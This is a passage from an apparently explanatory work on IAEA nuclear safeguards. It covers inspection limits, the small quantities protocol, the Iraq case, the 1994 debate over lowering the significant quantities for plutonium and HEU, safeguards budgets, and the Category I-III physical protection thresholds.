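Above that level, paragraph 80 of INFCIRC/153 sets ceilings on inspection effort. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, other than a reactor or a sealed store, the annual maximum is 30 person-days multiplied by the square root of its effective kilograms, but never less than one and a half person-years. The 800-tonne reprocessing plant, at roughly 8,000 effective kilograms, could receive up to about 2,700 person-days. A plant a quarter of the size could receive half as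 many. The formula therefore allows less inspection per kilogram at large plants, where measurement is weakest. The governments that negotiated INFCIRC/153 wanted a limit on intrusion.

A state can ask the agency to exempt small amounts from safeguards. The limit for plutonium and enriched uranium combined is one kilogram per country. Plutonium counts by weight and HEU by its uranium-235 content, while low enriched uranium counts by its weight times five times the square of its enrichment. The limit for uranium enriched to 5 percent is therefore 80 kilograms. The limits for natural uranium and thorium are 10 and 20 tonnes, the same weights as one SQ. Exemption is not automatic, and it lapses if the operator wants to process the material or store it together with safeguarded material.

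The same limits govern the small quantities protocol, which the agency introduced in the 1970s for countries with little or no nuclear material. As long as a country stayed below the exemption limits and had no material in a facility, the protocol suspended most of the detailed procedures in its agreement, including routine inspections. This saved both the country and the agency unnecessary work, but the agency had to rely on the country's own statement that it qualified.

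In 2005 the Board of Governors decided that the arrangement was a weakness. Under the revised protocol, a country has to submit an initial report on its material, tell the agency as soon as it decides to build a facility, and accept inspections. A country that already has or plans a facility cannot have a protocol. Roughly a hundred countries have a small quantities protocol, and most have accepted the revised text, but some still have the original because the revision needs each country's consent. Saudi Arabia had a small quantities protocol until 2024, when it asked to give it up as it prepared to run its first research reactor.

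### Iraq

All of these rules concern material that a state has declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a safeguards agreement, and through the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the declared fuel and found it in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it on the same site.

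The agency had met its goals on paper. No declared material was missing, even in amounts smaller than an SQ. In routine inspections, inspectors had access only to the plant's records and to "strategic points" agreed in advance, so they could be a few hundred metres from undeclared work without the right to look at it. The template allowed special inspections elsewhere, but the agency needed a reason to ask for one, and it had none because the accounts balanced.

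A lower SQ would not have helped either, because the undeclared plants used material that was not in the accounts, and no threshold for material in the accounts can detect that. Iraq's case concerns the scope of inspection, although critics of the SQ sometimes cite it alongside their complaints about the figures. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to seize the safeguarded HEU in its reactor fuel. Inspectors still found the fuel in place that November, and the war ended the plan. The episode bears on timeliness, since a state that has decided to break its promise openly may need only the time between two inspections to act.

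The safeguards textbook *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019) groups Iraq with South Africa and North Korea among the challenges that changed the system. In all three countries, the agency had to ask whether the state's declaration was complete as well as correct.

### Looking at the state as a whole

The agency began a reform called Programme 93+2 in 1993, and its main result was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts the protocol reports on much more than its nuclear material, such as uranium mines and fuel-cycle research, and gives inspectors access to more places. If the agency then finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use, as it first did in 1999. In countries with this conclusion, it could inspect some declared plants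 less than the Criteria required, an arrangement called integrated safeguards.

Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) divide the history of safeguards into three successive concepts: the original facility-level concept, integrated safeguards from about 2000, and the State-level concept, which the agency introduced in 2004. Under the State-level concept, agency staff write a separate inspection approach for each country. They work out the plausible paths by which the country could acquire material for a weapon, including paths through undeclared plants, and then decide which steps on those paths to watch most closely.

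They also consider six "State-specific factors": the type of agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn, the country's fuel cycle and technical abilities, the quality of its own accounting, the measures inspectors can apply there, its cooperation, and the agency's past experience in the country. The analysis of paths leaves out any judgement about whether the government wants a weapon.

The agency still uses the SQ after this change. It defines an acquisition path as the steps a state could follow to obtain one SQ of suitable material in metal form, and a typical performance target is a required probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a given time. The SQ is the same for every country, but the probability, the time allowed and the inspection effort can now differ between countries.

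Some governments, most prominently Russia, objected that tailored approaches could be used to treat countries unequally. The agency answered in 2014 that the concept applies to every state with a safeguards agreement and creates no new rights or obligations. Lyman warned in 2005 that enthusiasm for integrated safeguards might draw attention away from the basic accounting of declared material, noting that commercial plants still held vast amounts of plutonium and that a government could still supply a secret plant from a declared one.

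It has also become harder for outsiders to tell whether the agency meets its targets. In *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (2017), Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director general for safeguards at the agency, compared three of its annual safeguards reports. The report for 2000 gave detailed results. Of 276 facilities with direct-use material, 88 percent fully met the quantity goal and another 7 percent partially met it. For timeliness, the agency counted a goal as partially met if it had done the required work in more than 70 percent of the intervals. The report also analysed the reasons for each failure, without naming the country.

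The agency's report for 2010 merged quantity and timeliness into a single count of facilities with "objectives met". The agency evaluated 31 conversion and fuel fabrication plants in countries with integrated safeguards, and 23 had met the objectives. For 2015 it published no results on goal attainment, although it had added more financial information. Heinonen accepts that some change was natural as the agency moved away from uniform criteria. But he objects that member states no longer know whether the agency has met its goals for quantity and timeliness, while its staff must know because the guidelines still set minimum goals for both.

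The old percentages were an imperfect guide to a country's behaviour. Heinonen himself stresses that a missed goal is not evidence of diversion, since a broken camera or a late visit can cause it, and Iraq shows that a country can misbehave even when inspectors meet every goal. But the percentages did show whether the agency had done the inspection work behind its conclusions. By contrast, a government that read the 2015 report could learn that inspectors made 41 inspections at reprocessing plants in countries with integrated safeguards and spent 458 person-days on them, but not whether that was enough to notice the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium.

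## Are the significant quantities too high, and why have they not been lowered?

The significant quantities are probably too high for a technically capable state. In 1994 the IAEA's spokesman conceded that such a state could make a weapon with less than 8 kilograms of plutonium, and none of the weapon scientists who joined that year's public argument denied it. They disagreed about how much less, and about how skilled an adversary the figures should be set for. The figures have not been lowered mainly because lower ones would cost more, and the governments that would have to pay are the ones that oversee the agency.

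### The proposal for an eightfold cut

In the summer of 1994, German authorities seized plutonium and enriched uranium that smugglers had apparently brought from Russia. The seizures sounded small because newspapers compared them with the amount of plutonium supposedly needed for a bomb, which they put at anywhere from about 6 to 10 kilograms. One deal that the authorities broke up would reportedly have led to the sale of 4 kilograms of plutonium, half of the IAEA's significant quantity (SQ), for 250 million dollars.

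Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council thought the SQs themselves were wrong. On 18 August they wrote to Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, asking him to cut those for direct-use material about eightfold. They published their technical case four days later and revised it in April 1995.

| Material | IAEA figure | Proposed figure |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 kg |
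| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in HEU | 25 kg | 3 kg |

Cochran and Paine wrote that the existing values were "outdated, technically erroneous, and even dangerous". They argued that nobody could rule out a nuclear explosive made with well under 8 kilograms, even after allowing for losses and even for a country making its first weapon with old methods. The agency had set aside some techniques as special to nuclear-weapon states, but Cochran and Paine answered that American designers had known them by the early 1950s and that the key information was now public.

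They also objected to the kind of adversary the figures assumed. Safeguards apply to every non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, including countries with advanced nuclear industries such as Japan and Germany, so a single figure for all has to be set for the most capable. Their list of capable countries also included India, Israel and Pakistan, but these are weaker examples because they never joined the treaty.

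Cochran and Paine also argued that the SQ should be considerably less than the smallest amount a weapon could need, because a government might take material from more than one place. This argument sets no obvious lower limit, since a government with ten plants could take a tenth of the amount from each. Looking at all of a country's plants together addresses that problem better than repeatedly lowering the SQ, and the agency has since moved in that direction with its State-level concept.

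Cochran and Paine's objection to the allowance for losses is stronger. They called the allowance imprudent because a state could recover much of the material it lost in manufacture. Inspectors have a reason to count losses, but a definition based on what "cannot be excluded" should assume a state that wastes little.

### The 4-kilogram figure

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 1994 that the US Department of Energy, which makes American nuclear weapons, had recently lowered its estimate of the plutonium needed for a small weapon to 4 kilograms. Cochran and Paine, who reprint the press coverage with their report, explain that the department's classification policy had come to allow its experts to acknowledge this figure publicly. Because the figure reflects what the government was willing to say, it is good evidence that a weapon can be made with less than 8 kilograms, but much weaker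 evidence that 4 kilograms is the minimum.

The department's figure became a planning figure too. Moore, who calls it the "DOE SQ", takes it from a Los Alamos report of 2021.

Several American experts wanted a figure near this one. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government on nuclear arms, told the *New York Times* that if the SQ for plutonium was meant to represent the amount that is hazardous, it should fall "at least to four kilograms and perhaps somewhat less". William Quirk, a weapons expert at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cared less whether the right number was one, two or four kilograms, but thought that lowering the current one probably made sense if it was economically feasible. Ted Taylor, a former bomb designer at Los Alamos, praised the council for performing a public service.

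Cochran's evidence for 1 kilogram was harder to check than the evidence against 8. He told the *Times* that he had relied on his own calculations, a close reading of government documents, and conversations with weapon experts who did not want to be named. The *Times* added that the smallest weapons were thought to need expertise and equipment that only advanced nuclear states had. Cochran and Paine's published estimates likewise give 1 kilogram for the most capable designers and higher figures, though still below 8, for less capable ones.

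Physics therefore supports the view that a weapon can be made with less than 8 kilograms, and hardly anybody has disputed this. Whether the figure should be 1 kilogram or 4 depends instead on how capable a diverter the agency should plan for. Cochran and Paine assumed the most capable diverter, while the agency had assumed a beginner.

### Which adversary?

Carson Mark, who led weapon design at Los Alamos from 1950 to 1970, strongly opposed the proposal. He agreed that sophisticated designers could make weapons with less material, but he wasn't sure that terrorist groups could. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that announcing a lower standard would be a "self-deluding mistake".

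Mark was a considerable authority on what an unskilled group could do, but the SQ is meant for detecting diversion by governments. His doubt bears on how heavily to guard material against theft, and the protection categories already set much lower amounts for that. Cochran and Paine had encouraged this confusion by using smuggling cases to argue for changing the rules for inspecting states.

IAEA spokesman David Kyd said, "It is true that in weapons-sophisticated countries you can do it with less," which implies that the agency's figure suited countries that were not sophisticated. But the IAEA applies the same figure to every country, so it is least accurate for those with the most skill, many of which also have the largest civil stocks.

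In *Significant Quantities Rant* (2012), Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies found Cochran and Paine's case convincing "at least in some contexts", because a state with experience needs much less material than a terrorist group would. They still thought the SQ was a useful common reference point because it doesn't require estimating the skill of a particular state or group. They added that a White House official would find it easier to get approval for the IAEA's figure than for an intelligence estimate.

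The right number may also depend on the treaty. Governments have long discussed a separate treaty to end production of plutonium and HEU for weapons, which would also bind nuclear-weapon states. According to *Addressing Disparities in a Non-Discriminatory Fissile Material Treaty* (2023), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), negotiators would have to reconsider what counts as a significant quantity because some parties would hold large stocks outside safeguards.

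### The agency's reply

Bruno Pellaud, the deputy director general in charge of safeguards, answered the council on 13 September 1994. He agreed that the values came from analyses more than 25 years old, but wrote that the agency had reviewed them repeatedly. Each time, it had considered the mass of material, its isotopic composition, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and had found "not sufficient justification" for a change.

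Pellaud did not dispute the council's physics. He listed cost alongside the technical factors, so a review could have found the figures too high on physical grounds and still kept them. He did not say in the letter how much weight cost had, or give a date for any review. Kyd had been blunter three weeks earlier, when he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that the benchmarks were too high, but that its member states set them. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. The 121 governments then in the agency preferred the higher figures, partly because lower ones would make inspections substantially more expensive.

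Pellaud also argued that critics give the SQ too much weight. The assurance that inspectors provide depends on the SQ, the probability of detection and the timeliness goal together. It is a continuum, because inspectors have some chance of detecting the loss of any amount, including less than one SQ.

The store of 100 cans from the discussion of sampling, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium, illustrates his point. Inspectors who check 44 of the cans have these chances of noticing a loss:

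| Plutonium missing | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 2 kg | 44% |
| 4 kg | 69% |
| 8 kg | 90% |
| 16 kg | 99% |

The chance of detection does not jump at 8 kilograms, and a government that took 4 would still run a serious risk of being caught. Pellaud's answer is good for stores like this one. The SQ sets a point on the detection curve, and the inspection effort is based on that point.

At a large plutonium reprocessing plant, the chance of detection barely rises with the size of the loss in the range that matters. With the 80-kilogram error of the 800-tonne plant discussed earlier, an annual balance has about a 6 percent chance of raising an alarm over a loss of 8 kilograms, so "some probability" is barely more than the 5 percent false alarm rate. Lowering the SQ from 8 kilograms to 1 would not improve the balance, because the error comes from the plant. It would only widen the gap between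 the target and what the method can detect.

Cochran and Paine saw that gap as the agency's real motive. They wrote that officials' reasons for keeping the old values included shortfalls in the safeguards budget and the inability of certain plants to meet even the current standard. They thought a plant that cannot meet a standard of 8 kilograms is a reason for worry.

### A fuel plant under a lower figure

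Cochran and Paine illustrated the effect of their proposal with a simplified plant that makes reactor fuel containing plutonium. It handles about 700 kilograms of plutonium a year, and each year it sends out about 15 kilograms less than it took in. The operator says the difference is still inside the equipment. Instruments outside the sealed process lines can measure this held-up material, but only to within about 10 percent.

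In the first year, the uncertainty is 10 percent of the 15 kilograms of plutonium held up in the equipment, or 1.5 kilograms. If nobody cleans out the equipment, the held-up plutonium reaches 75 kilograms after five years and the uncertainty reaches 7.5 kilograms. Cochran and Paine reasoned that with an SQ of 8 kilograms, the IAEA would become seriously concerned only after about five years, whereas with an SQ of 1 kilogram it would have to ask for a shutdown and a clean-out within the first year.

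The example closely resembles the real fuel plant at Tokai in Japan. It also shows why the operators of such plants feared a lower SQ. If the SQ were 1 kilogram instead of 8, a plant would need instruments eight times as accurate to run as long between clean-outs.

However, the SQ explains only part of the five-year delay. Cochran and Paine compare the uncertainty directly with the SQ. If the 10 percent in their example is one standard deviation, the smallest loss an inspector could reliably detect is 3.29 times that uncertainty. The table shows how many months the plant could run before each measure reached one SQ.

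| SQ for plutonium | Months until the uncertainty equals one SQ | Months until the smallest reliably detectable loss equals one SQ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 64 | 19 |
| 4 kg | 32 | 10 |
| 1 kg | 8 | 2 |

An agency that insisted on reliably detecting 8 kilograms would have to ask for a clean-out after about a year and a half. It could therefore achieve much of the improvement Cochran and Paine wanted at such a plant without lowering the significant quantity, if it could make the operator act on the existing one. At Tokai, the agency could not make the operator do so for years.

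Cutting the plutonium SQ to 1 kilogram would also have affected other rules. A country can ask the agency to exempt up to 1 kilogram of plutonium from safeguards, and that amount would have become a whole SQ. The agency would probably have had to reconsider the small quantities protocols, which are tied to the same limit. The SQ would also have fallen below the 2 kilograms at which the strictest guarding begins. These problems don't make 1 kilogram the wrong figure, but adopting it would have required changes beyond the SQ itself. A figure of 4 kilograms would have avoided them because it is above both limits.

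Cochran and Paine pointed out that a lower SQ would also require inspectors to visit small inventories more often, to guard against a state combining several of them. The IAEA now routinely statistically evaluates the material balance of every bulk-handling plant whose inventory or throughput exceeds one SQ, according to *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), its annual report to member states on safeguards. A lower SQ would extend these evaluations to smaller plants.

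### What it would cost

Kyd said the agency was spending 68 million dollars a year on inspections in 1994, and thought this could easily double if the agency had to account for cumulative losses at lower levels. At the time, the agency had about 200 inspectors for some 1,000 facilities in 60 countries.

Moore estimates that if the SQ for plutonium were halved to 4 kilograms, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often to keep a state from diverting a whole SQ between visits, which would have "a huge impact" on the funding that safeguards need.

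The two estimates do not fit together well. If inspections rose in proportion as the SQ fell, the council's eightfold cut would have multiplied them by eight, but Kyd spoke of a doubling. Moore's rule probably works best for plants where plutonium builds up gradually, since half the SQ takes half as long to accumulate. It works less well for a large store. Inspectors visit a store of separated plutonium monthly because of the conversion time, whether it holds 5 SQs or 500. A lower SQ there would mainly require them to check a larger sample. With an SQ of 1 kilogram, inspectors in the 100-can example would be looking for a loss smaller than the contents of one can. They would have to check nearly all the cans and measure the contents accurately, rather than just confirm that each can was there.

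Cochran noted in 2005 that substantially lower SQs could also change the estimated conversion times. Since the timeliness goals are based on these estimates, the inspection schedule might have to change along with the sample size. Kyd and Moore both gave rough, order-of-magnitude cost estimates, but neither published plant-by-plant figures.

The industry objected that lower quantities would raise its own costs. Marilyn Meigs, a senior official at the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, told the *New York Times* that companies would have to refit factories, trucks, planes and trains to measure smaller quantities. "It would drive the economics haywire," she said, and nobody would do it. She suspected that the council's hidden agenda was to shut down reprocessing.

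Cochran did not really deny having the preference she suspected. He replied that the world would be better off without weapons-usable materials in commerce. Where the council could not persuade other countries of this, he wanted safeguards that could adequately protect the material, based on "hard facts, not myths". His motive has no bearing on whether the figure is right, but it explains why the industry saw the proposal as an attack. If a lower SQ made commercial plutonium too expensive to safeguard, Cochran would have seen that as evidence against using plutonium commercially, while Meigs would have seen it as a reason to keep the old SQ.

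Meigs also said that no diversion had ever taken place from a safeguarded site, and that the international community should focus on getting renegade nations to accept the existing safeguards. Iraq's secret enrichment programme gives her second point some support. Her first point offers less reassurance about large reprocessing plants, where the accounts could hardly have revealed a small diversion.

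### Who would pay today?

The agency's work has grown since 1994. According to Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Teaching slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), which still describe the SQs as "overly generous", show the plutonium and HEU under safeguards rising from 20 tonnes in 1984 to 420 tonnes in 2019. Over the same period, the verification budget rose from about $70 million to $160 million, not adjusted for inflation. The 1984 tonnage is doubtful, since Kyd's figure for 1994 is no higher, but the amount of material has clearly grown much faster than the budget.

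*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates 171.4 million euros to nuclear verification in 2026, or 39 percent of the IAEA's operational regular budget of 436.1 million. Doubling this amount would increase the operational budget by almost 40 percent and raise verification's share of it to 56 percent. Doubling inspections alone would cost less, because the verification programme also pays for laboratories, equipment and analysis.

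Member states have instead held the agency's budget down. The Secretariat proposed to raise the 2026–2027 budget in line with prices, but governments agreed to keep it at the 2025 level in cash terms. The agency calculates that this removes 51 million euros over the two years. Some governments also pay late. In a statement on the agency's 2025 accounts, the EU expressed strong concern that 124.2 million euros, nearly a third of that year's regular budget assessment, was still unpaid, and warned of a serious liquidity risk.

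A larger safeguards budget would reopen a dispute over what the agency is for. Verification already receives about as much as the four programmes for nuclear power, other uses of nuclear techniques, safety and security, and the management of technical cooperation combined. The G77 (2026), a large group of developing countries that issues joint statements with China, wants a balanced distribution of the regular budget that reflects the equal importance of the agency's statutory pillars, including the promotion of peaceful nuclear technology. The group was not discussing the SQ, but a government that wants more help with cancer treatment or crops has little reason to vote for more inspections of other countries' plutonium.

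These political obstacles are larger than the legal ones. Changing the SQ would not require amending INFCIRC/153 or the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The caps on inspection effort in INFCIRC/153 do not depend on the SQ, and they leave room for more inspection. For a fuel plant with 700 kilograms of plutonium, the cap is about 790 person-days a year.

Technology has weakened the cost objection since 1994. NTI's *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (2022) attributes significant savings to widespread computer use and better agency equipment. The IAEA's 2025 report gives recent examples. Equipment now sends data from some plants to the agency's offices, so inspectors don't have to travel to collect it. The agency has also authorised machine-learning software to review surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada, which substantially reduces the time inspectors spend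 on this task.

The IAEA's safeguards department, though, has about 55,600 registered items of equipment, which cost more than 259 million euros. The agency expects that, from the late 2020s, replacing them will cost more than its past funding for this purpose. Even with better instruments, operators would still bear the cost of stopping a plant and cleaning it. The objection that a lower SQ would be unaffordable is therefore weaker than it used to be for the agency, but about as strong as before for the industry.

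### Are some figures too low?

A general cut is based on the assumption that all the values are too high. Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko questioned this in a 2016 *Nonproliferation Review* article, *IAEA "Significant Quantity" Values: Time for a Closer Look?* They compared the SQs of various materials and the categories that national regulators use, and concluded that the present values could leave some materials under-regulated and subject others to disproportionately tight accounting. They suggested ways to make safeguards more effective and cheaper, and acknowledged the drawbacks.

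The SQ for low enriched uranium is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, whether the material is ordinary reactor fuel or uranium enriched to just below 20 percent. A value that is right for one is unlikely to be right for the other, so the SQ can be too loose for the more enriched material and too strict for the less enriched.

This approach suits a frozen budget better than the council's, because the agency could use effort saved on one material to monitor another more closely. But some operators would face stricter accounting, and governments would have to agree on which materials were over-regulated. The article has not persuaded the agency, though Moore cited it in 2025 when he warned of a possible "hole" in the system.

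### Counting bombs

Changing the SQ would also change news reports, because journalists and officials use it to estimate how many weapons a stockpile could produce. Cochran and Paine made this part of their case in 1994, when the CIA estimated that North Korea had separated 8 to 9 kilograms of plutonium. That was about one SQ by the IAEA's figure and eight or nine by the figure Cochran and Paine proposed. They argued that reporters who relied on the IAEA's figure were giving the public a false sense of security.

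Dalnoki-Veress and his colleagues had the opposite complaint, that people who misuse the SQ tend to exaggerate how many weapons a stock could make. In 2012 the *Economist* cited an Israeli official's claim that Iran's 100 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent would be enough for up to four weapons if enriched to 90 percent. That stock contained only 20 kilograms of uranium-235, less than one SQ. The White House had announced that it had helped remove more than 400 kilograms of HEU from other countries, "enough for 16 nuclear bombs". This is 400 divided by 25, which treats the material as pure uranium-235. At an average enrichment of 36 percent, the three specialists' estimate, the material would contain 144 kilograms of uranium-235, or just under 6 SQs.

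Their own correction has a different error. They recommend converting the uranium into effective kilograms, which gives 52 for the removed HEU, and then dividing by the 25 kilograms of an SQ to get about two. This mixes two scales, because SQs are measured by the plain weight of uranium-235. Under the glossary's definition, the answer is 6 SQs.

Under the council's proposal, the same arithmetic would put Iran's June 2025 stock of 60 percent uranium at 88 SQs instead of 10.6, with no change in the material or in Iran's abilities. A lower SQ would make inspectors look for smaller losses, which is the purpose of the change. It would also give anyone who wanted to alarm the public a much larger figure to quote. The agency could reduce that risk by explaining that the SQ is a planning figure, but writers have ignored such explanations since 1980.

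### Reform without a new number

Pellaud had told the council in 1994 that, as part of a programme to strengthen safeguards, the agency was studying the effects of changing its parameters and would present a proposal to the Board of Governors in March 1995. The programme led to the Additional Protocol and wider access for inspectors, but did not change the SQs. After Iraq, the agency had good reason to give priority to undeclared plants. Wider access was also easier to defend than lower SQs, because it addressed a failure that everybody had seen.

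The latest reform follows the same pattern. The agency's 2025 report to its member states describes a revised procedure for writing State-level approaches, completed in 2024 after a project that began in 2019, but no review of the SQ values. Staff estimate how long a country would need to complete each path to weapons material, and sort the paths into those that would take two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more. Shorter paths and more sensitive materials get more inspection.

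The process now depends more heavily on the SQ. To keep the estimates consistent, experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the agency define a model secret plant, with standard times for processing one SQ. If the SQ changed, the agency would have to redo these times, and then perhaps the inspection plans it had developed or updated for 45 countries under the new procedure by June 2025.

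The agency also designed the procedure to stay within its existing resources. In almost all of these countries, the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell, and a few needed a limited increase. This is a sensible use of a fixed budget because it moves inspectors towards where a loss would matter most. But it also sets in advance how much detection the agency can afford, and a lower SQ would require more.

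The agency still relies on the old figures in Iran, its hardest case. At the end of July 2025 it reminded Iran that the agency's goal is to detect the diversion of one SQ of HEU within one month, and that verification of Iran's declared HEU was therefore overdue (IAEA 2026). Lowering the SQ to 3 kilograms would not have strengthened the agency's claim, because Iran had far more than one SQ by either measure and inspectors could not get in to check.

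## How do Categories I, II and III grade the protection of nuclear material?

Holders find the category of their material in a table, based on its type, amount and, for uranium, enrichment. The table does not use significant quantities (SQs). Category III requires little more than controlled access. Category I requires vetted staff and guards who can quickly call in a response force. Specialists call this the graded approach, meaning that protection should rise with the consequences of a theft.

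### The table

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear sites and nuclear exports, reprints the table from Revision 5 of the IAEA's recommendations (INFCIRC/225) in *Appendix M to Part 110* of its regulations.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | At least 2 kg | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
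| Uranium-233, unirradiated | At least 2 kg | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium at 20% or more (HEU) | At least 5 kg | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium at 10% to just under 20% | – | At least 10 kg | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium above natural but under 10% | – | – | At least 10 kg |
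| Irradiated fuel made from natural or depleted uranium, thorium or low enriched uranium (under 10% fissile) | – | Any amount | – |

The uranium-235 rows count only the mass of that isotope, as the SQ does. The plutonium row excludes plutonium that is more than 80 percent plutonium-238, a heat-producing isotope, and so do the IAEA's SQs. Category I starts at a fraction of an SQ, partly because a thief could steal from more than one site.

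Amounts too small for Category III are uncategorized, as are fresh natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium in any quantity. INFCIRC/225 recommends protecting all of these at least "in accordance with prudent management practice", which leaves the details to the holder.

### Amount and enrichment together

Six kilograms of uranium-235 can be in Category I, Category III or no category, depending on how much uranium-238 it is mixed with. Doubling the amount changes the category at two of the three enrichments below.

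| Enrichment | 6 kg of uranium-235 | 12 kg of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Category I (in 6.7 kg of uranium) | Category I (in 13.3 kg) |
| 15% | Category III (in 40 kg) | Category II (in 80 kg) |
| 5% | No category (in 120 kg) | Category III (in 240 kg) |

Six kilograms of uranium-235 is in Category I if the uranium is enriched to 90 percent, because the Category I threshold for highly enriched uranium is 5 kilograms. At 15 percent enrichment, the same amount is only in Category III, because Category II starts at 10 kilograms. At 5 percent, it falls below Category III, which starts at 10 kilograms.

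Low enrichment also limits the category, whatever the amount. Uranium enriched below 20 percent never reaches Category I, and fresh uranium below 10 percent never goes above Category III. A power reactor's first load of fuel might be 80 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 percent. That contains 3,200 kilograms of uranium-235, which inspectors count as almost 43 SQs, but it needs only Category III protection. The two systems differ so much here because they are meant for different adversaries. The fuel would need further enrichment before it could be used in a weapon, and thieves would not have an enrichment plant, though a government might.

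Because the table's rows divide at fixed enrichment levels, a small change in enrichment can make uranium skip a category. At 9.9 percent enrichment, 100 kilograms of uranium has no category, but at 10 percent it is in Category II. Thirty kilograms of uranium moves from Category III to Category I when its enrichment rises from 19.9 to 20 percent.

### Fuel from a reactor

Spent fuel from a power station is Category II in any amount, though the same fuel was at most Category III when fresh, because it now contains plutonium. At about 1 percent plutonium, a tonne of spent fuel holds some 10 kilograms, five times the amount that would put separated plutonium in Category I. Spent fuel stays out of Category I because the plutonium is inside heavy, intensely radioactive assemblies, and a thief would still have to separate it from the rest of the fuel.

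Some research reactors use HEU fuel, and its category can fall after use. A footnote to the table allows a government to lower fuel that was Category I or II when fresh by one category, as long as the fuel gives off more than 1 gray per hour at one metre without shielding. The gray is the unit of absorbed radiation dose, and a few grays received in a short time can kill. Fresh HEU fuel containing 6 kilograms of uranium-235 is in Category I, and after use a government may treat it as Category II while it remains above that dose rate.

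Material at or below the same level, 1 gray per hour at one metre, counts as "unirradiated" in the table, even if it has been in a reactor. Radiation weakens over the years, so a fuel element left in a pond can move back up to its original category. The reduction is optional, and Revision 5 tells governments to consider carefully whether to use it if their adversaries might be willing to die.

The IAEA based the whole irradiated-fuel row on the needs of international transport, and a state may choose another category for fuel that it uses, stores or moves domestically.

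### What each category demands

Annex I of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is the shortest official list of duties. It covers material in international transport, including storage along the way, and the NRC reprints it word for word in *Appendix E to Part 73*.

| Category | Storage | Transport |
|---|---|---|
| III | An area with controlled access | Prior arrangements among sender, receiver and carrier, and agreement on where, when and how responsibility passes from one to the next |
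| II | Constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, inside a physical barrier with a limited number of controlled entry points, or equivalent protection | The same as Category III |
| I | All of the Category II measures, plus access only for people whose trustworthiness someone has checked, and guards in close communication with response forces | The same as Category III, plus constant surveillance by escorts in close communication with response forces |

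Each higher category adds to the storage duties of the one below. At Category III, the holder must know who enters the storage area. Category II adds constant surveillance by people or devices, and a barrier that slows intruders and limits entry to a few controlled points. Category I adds people who can stop a theft in progress. Under Annex I, the Category I measures aim to detect and prevent any assault, unauthorised access or unauthorised removal.

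Transport has only two levels of protection, because Categories II and III have the same duties. Both mainly require paperwork agreed in advance, so that somebody is responsible for the cargo at every moment of the journey. Shipments of more than 500 kilograms of natural uranium (which contains about 3.5 kilograms of uranium-235) have no category, but they do have a lighter duty. The sender must give notice of the means of transport and the expected arrival time, and somebody must confirm that the shipment arrived.

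INFCIRC/225 goes into much more detail, and unlike the original Convention it has always covered material that stays in one country. It divides a site into nested areas. The long-established protected area sits behind a barrier and contains vital areas, which hold equipment or material whose sabotage could release dangerous amounts of radiation. According to the Australian paper *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, written while Revision 5 was still a draft, the revision added an outer "limited access area", which lets the ordinary fence many sites already have count toward their protection. It also put more emphasis on testing, and for Category I material it mentioned for the first time force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking team tries to beat the guards.

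Annex I requires staff checks only at Category I, which looks late given NTI's finding about insiders. The NRC has reached a similar view of its own Category II rules. *Physical Security Requirements for Facilities With Category II Quantities* explains that the threat has changed and that the NRC understands the risks of the material better than when it wrote those rules. NRC staff therefore review each Category II site separately and may add licence conditions such as background checks, exit searches, alarm stations, patrols and closer coordination with the police.

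The written Category II rules require early detection of an outsider who enters the area without permission. The added measures are also meant to promptly detect any attempt to remove material, so they might catch an employee with a valid pass, who would not set off an alarm for unauthorized entry.

Deciding case by case lets the NRC fit the measures to the material and the site, but applicants cannot find all their duties in the regulations. The NRC will not discuss site-specific examples for security reasons, and it advises companies to talk to its staff early. This matters more as firms plan reactors that use high-assay low-enriched uranium, which the NRC defines as uranium enriched to between 5 and just under 20 percent. This range covers two rows of the table. Ten kilograms of uranium-235 is Category II at 12 percent enrichment and Category III at 8 percent.

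### The adversary a site must plan for

A category indicates how serious the loss of the material would be, but not who might try to take it. Governments describe these adversaries in a design basis threat, including the motives, skills, numbers and equipment of those inside and outside the site. Operators must design and test their protection against this threat.

A government uses information from its intelligence services and police to decide which threats a site operator should be able to defeat. The operator designs barriers, alarms and guard forces to match, and exercises test the whole system against an adversary of that kind. The NRC sets one such threat, called a design basis threat, for sabotage and another for theft or diversion.

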